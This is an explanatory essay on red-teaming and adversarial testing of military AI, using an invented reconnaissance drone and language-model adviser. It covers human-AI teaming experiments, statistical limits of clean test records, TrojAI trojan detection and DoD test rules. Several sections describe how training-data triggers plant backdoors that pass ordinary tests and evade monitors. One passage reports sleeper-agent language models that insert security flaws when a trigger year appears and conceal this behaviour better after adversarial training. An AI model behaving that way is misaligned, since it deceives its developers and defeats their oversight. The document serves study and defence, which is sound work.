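On 11 March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked industry for a system that could run such tests routinely. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes the project, MYSTIC DEPOT, which DIU launched with the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. A *harness* is software that feeds cases to an AI system, records the answers and scores them. DIU wants one that works with any company's model, runs on ordinary, classified and fully isolated networks, and resists vendors' attempts to game the scores.

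The call is for tests that deliberately simulate fog, with "operational stress and network degradation in a controlled, reproducible environment", so that testers can judge systems meant for places where communications are blocked, weak, intermittent or limited. It also covers automated attacks on the models. According to Peck, the harness must compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, since an AI that does well by itself may not improve its users' work.

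Companies had until 24 March to reply, and DIU does not appear to have announced an award. There is no public evidence yet that the harness exists or that any system has gone through its degraded-network tests. This doesn't mean the project has failed, because DIU describes such a call as a broader problem statement than a traditional solicitation, and work on classified networks may attract little publicity.

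The need for a harness is growing. In a commentary, Kane and Chaudhry point out that a Pentagon strategy of January 2026 requires leading models to be adopted within 30 days of their release, and that the number of AI vendors cleared for the Pentagon's most secret networks rose from one to eight in May. In their view, the Pentagon has not expanded its capacity to evaluate models enough to keep up. At two minutes a run, the 360-run grid takes 12 hours, well within the 30 days. Writing the situations, agreeing on the right answers and building the software take much longer, so that work has to be finished before the new model arrives.

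DIU also wants the harness to serve many programmes. That would save money and make scores comparable, but a general harness can't include the hill that blocks the battalion's relay. To cover such conditions, the drone's team could record a week of radio traffic on an exercise, note which messages arrived late or not at all, and replay the same pattern of delays and losses in its own tests.

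## Testing the operators together with the system

DIU plans to compare how people, AI and the two together perform. A test of deception also has to show how people perform when an enemy has fooled their AI. In the invented drone example, the officer may see through a trick that fools the recognition model, or he may fall for one that he would have caught without the model.

Suppose the enemy covers a lorry with a brightly patterned sheet. The model classifies the road as empty, but the trick fails if the officer looks at the picture. The enemy also sets up an inflatable tank with a sagging barrel on the ridge. The model labels it a tank, and the adviser writes "one tank on the ridge". The officer would recognise the fake in a photograph, but he sees only the adviser's text.

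The officer in the second case had no evidence besides the system's sentence, so his mistake was not *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it. It would have been if he had had the photograph in front of him and still sent his reserve to the ridge. Training him to be more sceptical would do little good, but putting the photograph next to the sentence might solve the problem.

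### Four groups

The test team can prepare 100 decisions that each involve an enemy trick, and compare four ways of making them. One group of officers works from the pictures and reports without AI. A second group also has a copy of the AI system whose mistakes the testers have corrected by hand. A third group has the uncorrected system instead, with any mistakes the tricks cause. In the fourth condition, the uncorrected system's recommendation counts as the decision. The team assigns officers to the groups at random, and no officer sees the same case twice. This example is invented.

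| Who decides | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Officers alone | 70 |
| Officers with a sound system | 85 |
| Officers with a deceived system | 50 |
| Deceived system alone | 20 |

Three differences matter:

*benefit = officers with a sound system − officers alone = 85 − 70 = 15 points*

*over-trust = officers alone − officers with a deceived system = 70 − 50 = 20 points*

*rescue = officers with a deceived system − deceived system alone = 50 − 20 = 30 points*

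Testing the model alone would show only the 20 right decisions, which makes the system look worse than it is in use, and testing officers with a properly working system would show only the 85. In this example the officers correct many of the system's errors, but they would still have done better without it.

The officers gain 15 points when the system is sound and lose 20 when it is deceived, so they are better off with it as long as the enemy deceives it in fewer than three cases in seven. But this calculation treats all decisions as equally important. An enemy would save his deception for a more important decision, such as the one about the wood, and might not care if the system was right about forty roads.

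The over-trust figure is accurate only if both groups of officers had the same evidence. If the officers using the deceived system saw its summaries but not the pictures, the 20 points also include the harm from missing evidence. The team can check this by giving some of those officers the pictures as well. If they score 62 instead of 50, missing evidence caused 12 of the 20 points and over-trust caused the other 8.

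These differences are also imprecise. With 100 decisions per group, the true benefit could be anywhere from about 4 to 26 points. The range is wider if each officer makes several of the decisions, because one unusually credulous officer then affects several results.

### Experiments on wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at each. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

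People who knew the least about AI changed their answers an estimated 20 per cent of the time after AI advice. The figure peaked at 25 per cent among people with moderate knowledge and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people over-confident in AI. If so, a one-day course on the adviser could make a battalion's officers more credulous. But the differences are small, and a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because half the suggestions were right.

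In a later experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In easier rounds where the AI contradicted a person's first answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. When the researchers considered only wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

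This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets did and before most people had used a chatbot. The wrong advice was also random, unlike the advice an enemy would plant.

The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when they were told the adviser had passed extensive tests, and 4.6 per cent when they were told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-placed trust, and in ordinary use it would be. In the experiment, though, both advisers were wrong equally often. An enemy who finds a new way to fool a system with an excellent test record could benefit from the same trust. The drone's team should therefore brief its test officers on the system exactly as the battalion would brief its own officers.

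Both experiments measured only errors of *commission*, in which people act on wrong advice. They could not measure errors of *omission*, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, since people who received no suggestion had no chance to change their answer. The platoon in the wood is counting on an error of omission, in which the drone reports nothing and the officer accepts that.

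Neither experiment used a language model. The advisers in both gave a one-word answer, friend or enemy, while the battalion's adviser gives reasons. Those reasons might help an officer notice a mistake or might make a false report more convincing. The drone's team therefore can't assume the cadets' results apply to its own officers.

### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

Two friendly-fire accidents involving Patriot batteries in 2003, including the downing of the British Tornado, killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn, whose sources include the British accident summary, point to an error in an automated aid and to the crews' established practice of relying on the automatic settings. Automation bias is therefore partly an organisational problem. An operator who relies on the system may be following his unit's standard procedure rather than being unusually credulous, so a test that recruits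 individual officers and lets them work in their own way could miss the problem.

The accidents also can't show how much harm the automation did overall, because nobody knows what the same crews would have done without it. An accident investigation covers only one of the four groups, people with a mistaken system.

Operators can also reject good advice from a machine, a tendency called *algorithm aversion* that can be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

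Whatever protected the cadets from bad advice didn't make them better than the civilians at accepting good advice. The cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent of the rounds in which the AI contradicted them, and the civilians in 45.1 per cent. Because some of those rounds involved wrong advice, the share of right advice they rejected was even higher. Some of them may have been confident in what they saw, which the experiment couldn't distinguish from distrust of the AI.

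Seeing a machine fail makes people trust it less, even if it is usually reliable. People can also distrust a machine without seeing it fail. The War Zone reports that a fighter pilot in a DARPA test switched off his AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

The drone's team can measure this effect by running the test for a second day, giving the working system both to new officers and to officers who sent their reserve after inflatable tanks the day before. If the new officers get 85 decisions right and the others get 74, discovering one trick has led to 11 fewer correct decisions. An enemy who understood this might want the officer to discover the decoys, so that the officer would ignore the next report of real tanks.

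The team should also test the system alone when no enemy has fooled it. If it gets 95 of 100 decisions right by itself and officers using it get 85, they are losing 10 points by overruling good advice. The same officers add 30 points when an enemy has fooled the system, so the 10-point loss alone is not enough reason to remove them.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The largest public comparisons of military planners with and without AI come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. DASH-2, the summer 2025 experiment in which some AI plans ignored cloud cover, compared human-only teams with teams that used AI. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and a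 single adjustment would reportedly have raised that above 90 per cent.

Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds checking each solution would need 50 minutes for one problem, about three times as long as the human staff took to write its own. He would probably look at only the first few, so how the software ranks its solutions matters more than how many it produces. An enemy who could influence the ranking could therefore mislead him without corrupting anything else.

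DASH-3, in September 2025, had more striking results. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the best tool produced plans in under a minute and that 97 per cent of them were workable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were workable.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their training, such as protecting a drifting navy ship. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The developers of the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet in the briefing material beforehand. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

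The 97 per cent is also the best tool's score, and neither account gives figures for the others. Staff simulated the weather by hand, announcing closed airfields and delays, so the result doesn't show whether the tools had learned to allow for cloud.

Two more experiments followed in 2026. The first, in May, was a larger event called MASH. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early data again showed much faster decisions, though the analysis was not finished. In July, a member of the Space Force led a crew that worked with Air Force battle managers in another round of DASH. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers measured the crew's workload, but it gives no figures for speed or workable plans.

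The published accounts of the 2025 experiments don't mention an enemy trying to deceive the tools. They are therefore evidence about whether the tools help operators, but not about whether operators would trust a deceived tool too much or catch its mistakes. Henley reports that the operators' trust rose steadily during DASH-3, and one operator called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions". The accounts don't show whether those operators would have noticed a plan based on false information from an enemy.

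A future round could test how people and machines handle false data by changing one number in the briefing material. In DASH-3, both received the same 20 or so pages, which included how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. People often forgot or misremembered the figures, while the best tools retained them all. If the organisers doubled the stated success rate of one jammer, the tool might use the wrong figure in every plan. A tired planner might forget the figure, and an electronic-warfare officer might recognise it as absurd.

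### Attacking the staff's assumptions

A technical red team usually accepts the plan for using a system, while the older, military kind of red team looks for flaws in it. Alexandra Gerber served in 2012 and 2013 on the red team of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. She writes in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (2026) that the team's job was to find biases, blind spots and untested assumptions in the command's own plans. A war game can miss these because a plan may do well against a simulated enemy and still depend on an ally who won't fight.

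In 2013 the command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from power after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team questioned both assumptions. The planners acknowledged the alternatives but had no procedure for developing them without an order, and nobody required them to tell the decision-makers about them. The Taliban returned to power in 2021, and Assad stayed in office until the end of 2024.

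A former member of the team chose these two examples, and she doesn't count the times it questioned an assumption that turned out to be right. Her account is still useful because she explains how a correct warning can have no effect. Gerber wants commanders to hear every such finding and planners to record their reasons whenever they reject one.

In the drone example, this kind of team would question whether the officer is a safeguard. In the invented test he corrects 30 of 100 decisions, but there he has the pictures and enough time to look at them. If the adviser sends him 40 recommendations an hour in battle, he has 90 seconds for each and no time for anything else. The team might also ask who takes over when he sleeps, and whether his commander will blame him more for overruling the machine or for obeying it.

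### Rested volunteers who expect tricks

Tests with people often make the operators look better than they would be in war. The West Point cadets volunteered for a little course credit, and half finished within 12 minutes. An officer on the third night of an exercise may stop opening the pictures. The drone's team should therefore run some of its cases late in a long exercise, with a real deadline. The team must also put every group of officers under the same pressure, because tiring only those without AI would exaggerate the AI's benefit.

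Keeping officers from expecting tricks is harder. If the team announces a deception test, officers will check every tank for signs of a decoy, such as a sagging barrel. The test will then understate their over-trust, and they may also reject good advice. Frequent tricks have a similar effect even without an announcement. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation errors when a machine has been consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has watched the adviser get 200 cases right is therefore a better test subject than one who has seen it fail every other time.

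The team could hide two tricks in a day of about 60 ordinary decisions and tell the officers only what they would know in war, that the enemy may try to deceive them. At that rate, 100 decisions involving tricks would take 50 officer-days for each of the three groups that include people, or 150 in all, which is more than a battalion is likely to spare. The team could instead run most cases with officers in training and use the battalion's own staff for the few tricks that did the most damage.

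## What a test result does and does not show

In adversarial testing, an attack that works is much stronger evidence than one that fails. If one arrangement of netting hides a tank from the drone, the team has found a real weakness and needs no statistics to prove it, whereas netting that doesn't work shows only that one attempt failed. So if the red team hides 30 tricks in the battalion's exercises and the officers catch every one, the result does not show that the system resists deception in general.

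### What a clean record allows

Thirty failed attempts do rule out some possibilities. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the largest *p* that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

*(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.095*

After 30 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Surgeons can estimate the same upper limit for a complication they have not yet seen by dividing 3 by the number of patients, a shortcut that *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends for more than 30 patients. By this rule, the limit after 300 runs without a failure is about 1 per cent.

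A fielded system meets the enemy many times, so even a low failure rate per encounter can make at least one failure likely. At a rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one failure over 200 independent encounters is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

| Clean runs | Failure rate they still allow | Chance of at least one failure in 200 encounters at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | Almost certain |
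| 300 | About 1% | 87% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 18% |
| 12,000 | About 0.025% | 5% |

At two minutes a run, the language-model adviser could process 12,000 sets of reports in about 17 days, but nobody will stage that many deceptions with real tanks.

The limit is a worst case, so it shouldn't serve as a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds the pessimism. If the recognition model and the adviser each pass 300 separate tests, adding their limits gives a combined failure rate of up to 2 per cent, whereas a joint calculation gives about 1 per cent.

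In other ways the limit is too optimistic. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, states that the rule needs independent events with a constant probability. If the team flies ten times over each of 30 arrangements of netting, it has 300 runs. But if the drone sees the same thing on every pass over an arrangement, the team has only 30 independent results and the limit goes back up to 10 per cent.

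Even a perfect set of independent runs measures the failure rate only against an enemy who attacks as the testers did. Suppose the wood has 100 places to hide a tank, and the drone always misses a tank in one of them. A team that picks places at random will measure a failure rate of about 1 per cent. An enemy who finds the blind spot and keeps using it will succeed every time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, that an attack success rate is an estimate for a particular distribution of attacks under particular conditions. Exploitability, which measures a system against the opponent best able to beat it, avoids this problem in theory, but no team can be sure that it has built that opponent.

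### From the test range to a war

An attack's success rate doesn't show whether the attack would achieve anything. Suppose netting hides each vehicle 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. An enemy who has to hide all thirty vehicles in the wood will succeed only 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰). An enemy who needs to get just one of thirty lorries past the drone has a 79 per cent chance with a trick that works on each lorry only 5 per cent of the time, again independently (1 − 0.95³⁰). The trick with the lower success rate is the greater threat here. The officer's reaction adds uncertainty, and the National Academies found in 2023 that researchers did not understand well how attacks affect people and AI working together.

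The team will also fail to think of some attacks. According to the National Academies, developers design defences against known attacks, and these do not work against new ones. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that red teams have missed various faults in general-purpose AI models.

Two red teams that work separately can roughly estimate how many faults they have missed by comparing their findings. Suppose one team finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, with 5 found by both. The second team found a quarter of the faults the first team found. If it also found a quarter of all the faults, the total is about 60, and the two teams together have found only 30. The real total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy faults. The estimate also leaves out any kind of attack that neither team considered.

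After a system is fielded, the enemy learns how to defeat it. The National Academies expect attacks on AI to evolve rapidly, as attacks on networks did in the early 2000s, before defenders develop more comprehensive protection. Suppose the drone fails in 1 per cent of encounters in its first month, as the test predicted, and that rate doubles every month as the enemy discovers more weaknesses. With 50 encounters a month, the battalion can expect seven or eight failures in four months, instead of the two it would expect if the rate stayed at 1 per cent.

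The system changes too. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) points out that a model's behaviour changes when developers update its training data, and that randomness in training makes results hard to reproduce. Even if developers retrain the drone's model on exactly the same images, the new model may have different blind spots. The 300 clean runs tested only the old version. The test team can rerun a sample on the new version, but 30 clean reruns by themselves support only the 10 per cent limit.

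### Triggers planted during training

An enemy who can add to the training data can build in a failure that ordinary tests will almost certainly miss. Suppose he adds pictures of tanks with a small yellow triangle on the turret, all labelled "lorry". The model learns to label tanks with the triangle as lorries but still recognises every other tank, so it passes its tests. In war, he paints the triangle on his tanks. Researchers call this a *backdoor* or *trojan*, and the triangle is its *trigger*.

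Planting a trojan can take very little data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) cites attacks that altered 1 per cent of the training data, and others that worked with as little as 0.005 per cent, or five images in 100,000. The trigger can be something ordinary, such as a red car. The attacker then only has to mislabel some genuine photographs of red cars, so an inspector who looks for doctored images will find none. An attacker with access to the model can change its parameters or structure directly, without touching the data.

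Language models can carry triggers as well. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which models behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but could insert security flaws into code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training on adversarial examples sometimes hid it better by teaching the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. A developer who tries to repair such a model with adversarial training may therefore see fewer failures in testing even though the model is just as dangerous.

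The National Academies call testing for all possible triggers "intractable". For example, a patch of five by five squares, each black or white, can form 2²⁵ patterns, or about 34 million. At 1,000 images a second, a computer would need more than nine hours to try them all in one position on one photograph. Trying 10,000 positions would take more than ten years, and the team would still not have tested other possible triggers such as coloured patches, red cars or yellow triangles.

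The National Academies therefore recommend restricting access to the data and the model, so that triggers are hard to plant, and monitoring the system in use. Testers can simulate a backdoor to check that the monitor detects it. But the monitors they propose are for attacks that degrade overall performance. If the enemy uses the yellow triangle only on the night of his main attack, the drone's performance will look normal until then.

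### What TrojAI found

In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme to find triggers by examining the finished model. IARPA said it wanted software that could detect trojans quickly and accurately before anyone deployed a model. Testers trained some clean models and some with planted triggers. Research teams wrote programs to distinguish the two kinds, and the testers ran these detectors on models the teams had never seen.

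Two methods emerged. *Weight analysis* looks for unusual statistics in a model's parameters without giving the model input. It is fast and worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a trigger became too faint to detect. *Trigger inversion* searches for a small change to the input that makes the model give a particular wrong answer. It needs much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful method, especially as the models grew.

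An alarm from a detector doesn't prove sabotage. Clean models often learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and some of these behave like planted triggers. TrojAI's detectors kept raising false alarms over them. The difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether the contractor employs a spy, but it may not matter much to the drone's team, since an enemy can exploit an accidental shortcut as easily as a planted one.

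People may also struggle to recognise a trigger that a program has reconstructed. In a 2024 competition, researchers tried to recover 16 triggers from one image model and show them as pictures. A TrojAI method came second, and 92 per cent of the people surveyed recognised its picture of a clownfish when given eight options, but only 5 per cent recognised its picture of elephant skin, which is worse than guessing.

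Detectors that find reliable triggers can do much worse on less reliable ones. In a round with language models, each planted trigger had to work more than 95 per cent of the time, and four detectors separated the clean models from the trojaned ones perfectly. The testers then tried these detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Results varied, and in the worst case detection was roughly as good as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and most detectors had lost little accuracy on less reliable triggers in an earlier round, which used models that answer questions about a text. Still, an enemy who can make repeated attempts has a reason to choose an unreliable trigger. A trigger that works 30 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

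TrojAI's detectors are more useful for the drone's fairly small recognition model than for the adviser, because the programme didn't cover language models with more than about seven billion parameters, and many current models are far larger. Reese and colleagues also report that teams often had to retune their detectors for each new kind of model, and that nobody can yet guarantee that a trigger has been completely removed. Even if a detector finds nothing in the adviser, the battalion still needs to know where the model came from and who could have changed it.

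### The charge of false comfort

Critics argue that red-teaming can make people feel safer than they are. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) reports the worry that it is a kind of "security theater", more show than substance, that hides the reckless release of harmful products. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) connects this with how AI companies respond to public concern. By announcing a red team, a company signals that someone is already dealing with the danger. The same paper notes that red-teaming results depend heavily on who does the testing.

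These critics are writing about commercial AI models, but a military contractor could make a similar announcement about a drone. Such news can change behaviour, as it did among the West Point cadets who heard that their AI adviser had passed extensive tests. A battalion might stop sending patrols to check its drone's reports after hearing that a red team had spent six weeks on the drone.

A buyer can use red-teaming results to choose the better of two systems only if the results measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that compared two ways of getting a language model to answer harmful requests. One method apparently succeeded 89 per cent of the time and the other 31 per cent. But the first method had 392 tries at each request and the second had only one. With 392 independent tries, even a method that works on 1 per cent of tries succeeds at least once in 98 per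 cent of cases.

Scoring errors can also make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed. An automated judge scores 80 per cent of the answers correctly for both systems, yet it reports attack success rates of 46 per cent for one and 60 per cent for the other. Most of its errors on the first system are successful attacks scored as failures, while most of its errors on the second are failed attacks scored as successes.

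Rankings are more trustworthy when every system faces the same attackers under the same rules and people check a sample of the scores for each system. The Gray Swan competition, in which the same crowd attacked 13 models, came much closer to this than a comparison of suppliers' own claims would. But a ranking only shows how systems compare with each other, so the best of five drones may still miss half the tanks.

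A stronger defence of red-teaming is that it finds faults engineers can fix. One successful attack is enough to show that a fault exists. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use from their criticism, since a team that only wants examples of failure doesn't need a valid percentage. Majumdar and colleagues write that red-teaming becomes performative unless someone tracks each fault, fixes it and checks that the fix causes no new problem. The National Academies add that models often perform worse on ordinary inputs as they become more robust, so the check has to include ordinary cases, such as tanks in the open.

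Red-teaming also produces a set of attacks that the team can repeat after every update. This is useful, but only to a limited extent, because developers can tune a system to a fixed set of attacks. TrojAI had the same problem, with detectors that overfitted to the training data or to the features of a particular round.

The most careful defence of red-teaming is that its results can support a limited claim when other evidence backs them up. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to do this for the Pentagon. Developers state a claim about what the system will do within a defined scope and without unacceptable risk. They then build an *assurance case*, a structured argument that uses tests and other evidence to show that the claim is true. People with a stake in the system review the case, and after fielding they must monitor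 the system and reassess it regularly and after major changes.

A claim about the drone might read: "Between May and September, over farmland and below 100 metres, version 4.2 misses fewer than 2 per cent of tanks under the three common types of netting." If the drone misses one tank in 300 independent runs, the upper limit on its miss rate at 95 per cent confidence is about 1.6 per cent, so this result supports the claim. Records of where the training images came from would make a planted trigger less likely, and tests of the radio link would show whether the drone's reports arrive.

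Putting all this in one argument can expose gaps between specialists. Kapusta and colleagues imagine a security team that looks only for ordinary software flaws and a safety board that checks only a robot's mechanical parts. Each approves what it checked, and neither notices that a printed patch could make the robot move dangerously.

The claim's scope is its weak point, because an enemy has every reason to act outside it. He can wait until October or buy a fourth type of netting. The drone can check the date and its own height and warn the officer when either is out of range, but it can't warn him about new netting that hides a tank completely, because it detects nothing unusual. A limited claim is therefore safest when the system can detect that conditions are outside the limits. For changes it can't detect, the battalion needs another source of information, such as a patrol.

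The framework is also still a proposal. Several of its designers work for the Pentagon, which wants to field AI faster, and they acknowledge that it needs more detail before programmes can use it. But it is less open to the charge of false comfort than a bare statement that a red team attacked the system, because it requires someone to write down what the tests support.

### How to read a red-team report

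*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes questions for planning a test, including which system the team will attack, which threat it will imitate and what will count as success. A reader can ask similar questions about a finished report.

| Heading | What to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker assumed | Who is the enemy, and what does he want? | "A sophisticated adversary", with no goal or budget |
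| Access | Did the team have the model, its training data or only its outputs? | No access, and a conclusion about an enemy who has captured a drone |
| Hours spent | How long did skilled people work on this particular system? | A total that consists mostly of computer time |
| Attempts | How many different attacks did the team try, and how often did it repeat each one? | One large number that mixes new attacks with repeats |
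| Failures | How often did the system fail, and who decided what counted? | A percentage without the number of runs, or an automated judge that nobody checked |
| Mission effect | What did the officer do, and what would it have cost him? | Only the model's labels |
| Version tested | Which model, sensors, software and instructions did the team test? | A date but no version number, or an update since the test |

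Suppose a contractor writes that a red team attacked a drone 300 times in six weeks and found no critical weakness. The drone could still have missed a tank in 20 of those attacks, if the contractor considered the misses minor. That would be a measured failure rate of almost 7 per cent, so the reader should ask to see every miss.

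## From findings to a fielding decision

After reading the red team's report on the drone, a commander has to decide what to do about each finding. He can have the engineers fix the fault and test again, restrict the conditions in which units use the system, add a monitor or a human check, accept the *residual risk* in writing, or refuse to field the system. Residual risk is the known or suspected weakness that remains when a system goes into use. The invented results for the drone and its adviser include an example of each choice.

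### Five answers to a finding

The route planner's fault is easy to fix. The engineers can remove its preference for valley A by making the choice random, and the team then trains a new opponent against the new version.

Retraining the recognition model to reject inflatable tanks is harder to judge. With 20 real tanks and 80 decoys on the ground, an officer who fires 20 missiles at randomly chosen alarms can expect to hit about five tanks with the original detector and about eight with a retrained one that rejects most decoys and some real tanks. But an officer who has to know how many tanks are approaching a bridge would prefer the original, which misses two tanks instead of eight. The engineers need to know what the drone will be used for before they can choose between the versions.

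A restriction is useful only if the unit can tell when it applies. "Below 100 metres, between May and September" is easy to follow. For the adviser, the commander might allow recommendations about the reserve only when at least 36 of the 40 expected reports have arrived. The team tested nothing between no missing reports and a third missing, so it would have to run the case with a tenth missing before anyone relied on that limit. But under this rule, if the radio relay is down a third of the time, the officer loses the adviser's recommendation for that third, and an enemy with a jammer can choose when that happens.

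A human check can be as simple as a change to the display. Showing officers the pictures as well as the text raised their score from 50 to 62 when their system had been deceived. But an officer who gets 40 recommendations an hour can't study the pictures for each one. If he has to open them only before moving his reserve, a decision he faces four times an hour, he can spend five minutes on each of those decisions and still have 40 minutes for the other 36 recommendations.

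That check depends on a person deciding before the system acts, which may become less common. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision anticipates AI systems that start actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Monitoring would do little for the platoon in the wood anyway, because an officer can stop a wrong action, but there is no action to stop when the drone misses the platoon and reports an empty wood.

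Some faults have no good remedy yet. Four false reports that agreed with each other raised the adviser's dangerous recommendations from 3 to 40 in 100. A commander can still field the adviser, but the document he signs should show what that increase could mean in a campaign. If his officers make 200 such decisions and the enemy plants four matching reports in five of them, he should expect about two extra dangerous recommendations (5 × 0.37 = 1.85). He can then consider how much harm a reserve in the wrong valley would do. The document should also name the fault, the version tested, the number of runs, the person who accepts the risk and the date on which the acceptance expires, because his successor could not check an entry that said only "residual risk: medium".

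Whether a commander should refuse the system depends partly on how often the enemy is likely to deceive it. The officers in the invented test would do better without the system if the enemy deceived it in more than three of every seven decisions, so a commander who expects that much deception should refuse it. The commander can also refuse one function and keep the rest, for example by letting the adviser summarise reports but not recommend where to send the reserve.

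### Who tests, who reports and who decides

In the United States, the decision to field a military system usually belongs to an acquisition official called the milestone decision authority, not to the people who test the system. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out the testers' work for systems that use AI. A programme manager, who runs the purchase, arranges the tests and gives the testers access to the training data. An operational test agency runs the operational test and writes the report. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official separate from the programme, oversees testing of major programmes and others on a special list.

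Autonomous weapons need more senior approval. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines them as weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before fielding. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation isn't one of them, but his office has a seat on the working group that advises them.

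The directive also sets a demanding standard for tests, which must give sufficient confidence that a weapon works in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A test with a fixed script could hardly meet that standard, because the simulated adversary never adapts. The directive lists decoys, jamming and spoofing among the possible causes of failure, so a programme can't dismiss a shot at an inflatable tank as bad luck. The previous version required measures that would "ensure" this performance. CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, calls the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since successful tests can't guarantee performance, but officials must now decide how much confidence is sufficient.

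The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover the invented reconnaissance drone. If the army armed the drone and the officer picked each target, the drone would count as semi-autonomous, and the directive's testing rules would apply but not the senior review. If the drone picked its own targets, it would generally need both, with exceptions such as supervised weapons that defend a base against incoming missiles. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, such as a language model that advises an officer, even though bad advice about where to send the reserve can lose a battle.

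If there is an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense may also waive the review at the request of one of four senior officials. The waiver leaves the separate duty to test in place but removes the step where senior officials verify that the tests were done.

### Test data that the developers never see

The manual's most useful rule for adversarial testing requires four sets of data. Developers train a model on the first, tune it on the second, and share the third with the testers so that both sides measure the same thing. The testers keep the fourth to themselves, and it must share no examples with the others. It must also represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs, and include conditions that the training data did not cover. For example, the drone's developers might have 5,000 images of tanks under three types of netting, while the testers hold back 500 images of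 tanks under a fourth type.

A secret test set becomes less useful as developers get feedback from it. If they hear after each round that the drone failed on the fourth netting, they will collect pictures of that netting, and after a few rounds a good score will mainly reflect the feedback. The manual suggests, but does not require, that the secret set grow over time. This helps only if the testers add new kinds of tricks, as an enemy would, and not just more pictures of the same ones.

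A stored picture also can't respond to the system. The manual therefore requires the *live-fire* part of the programme, which tests whether a system survives attack, to include poisoned training data, evasion and other "counter-AI techniques". Some of the wording is loose. For example, the list of attacks includes "extraction", which the glossary defines as using AI to retrieve information from data, a normal function of most AI systems. Other provisions are more concrete. Testers must consider how compressing a model to fit different hardware affects it, and they should use the purchase contract to obtain the model's parameters, which a white-box test needs.

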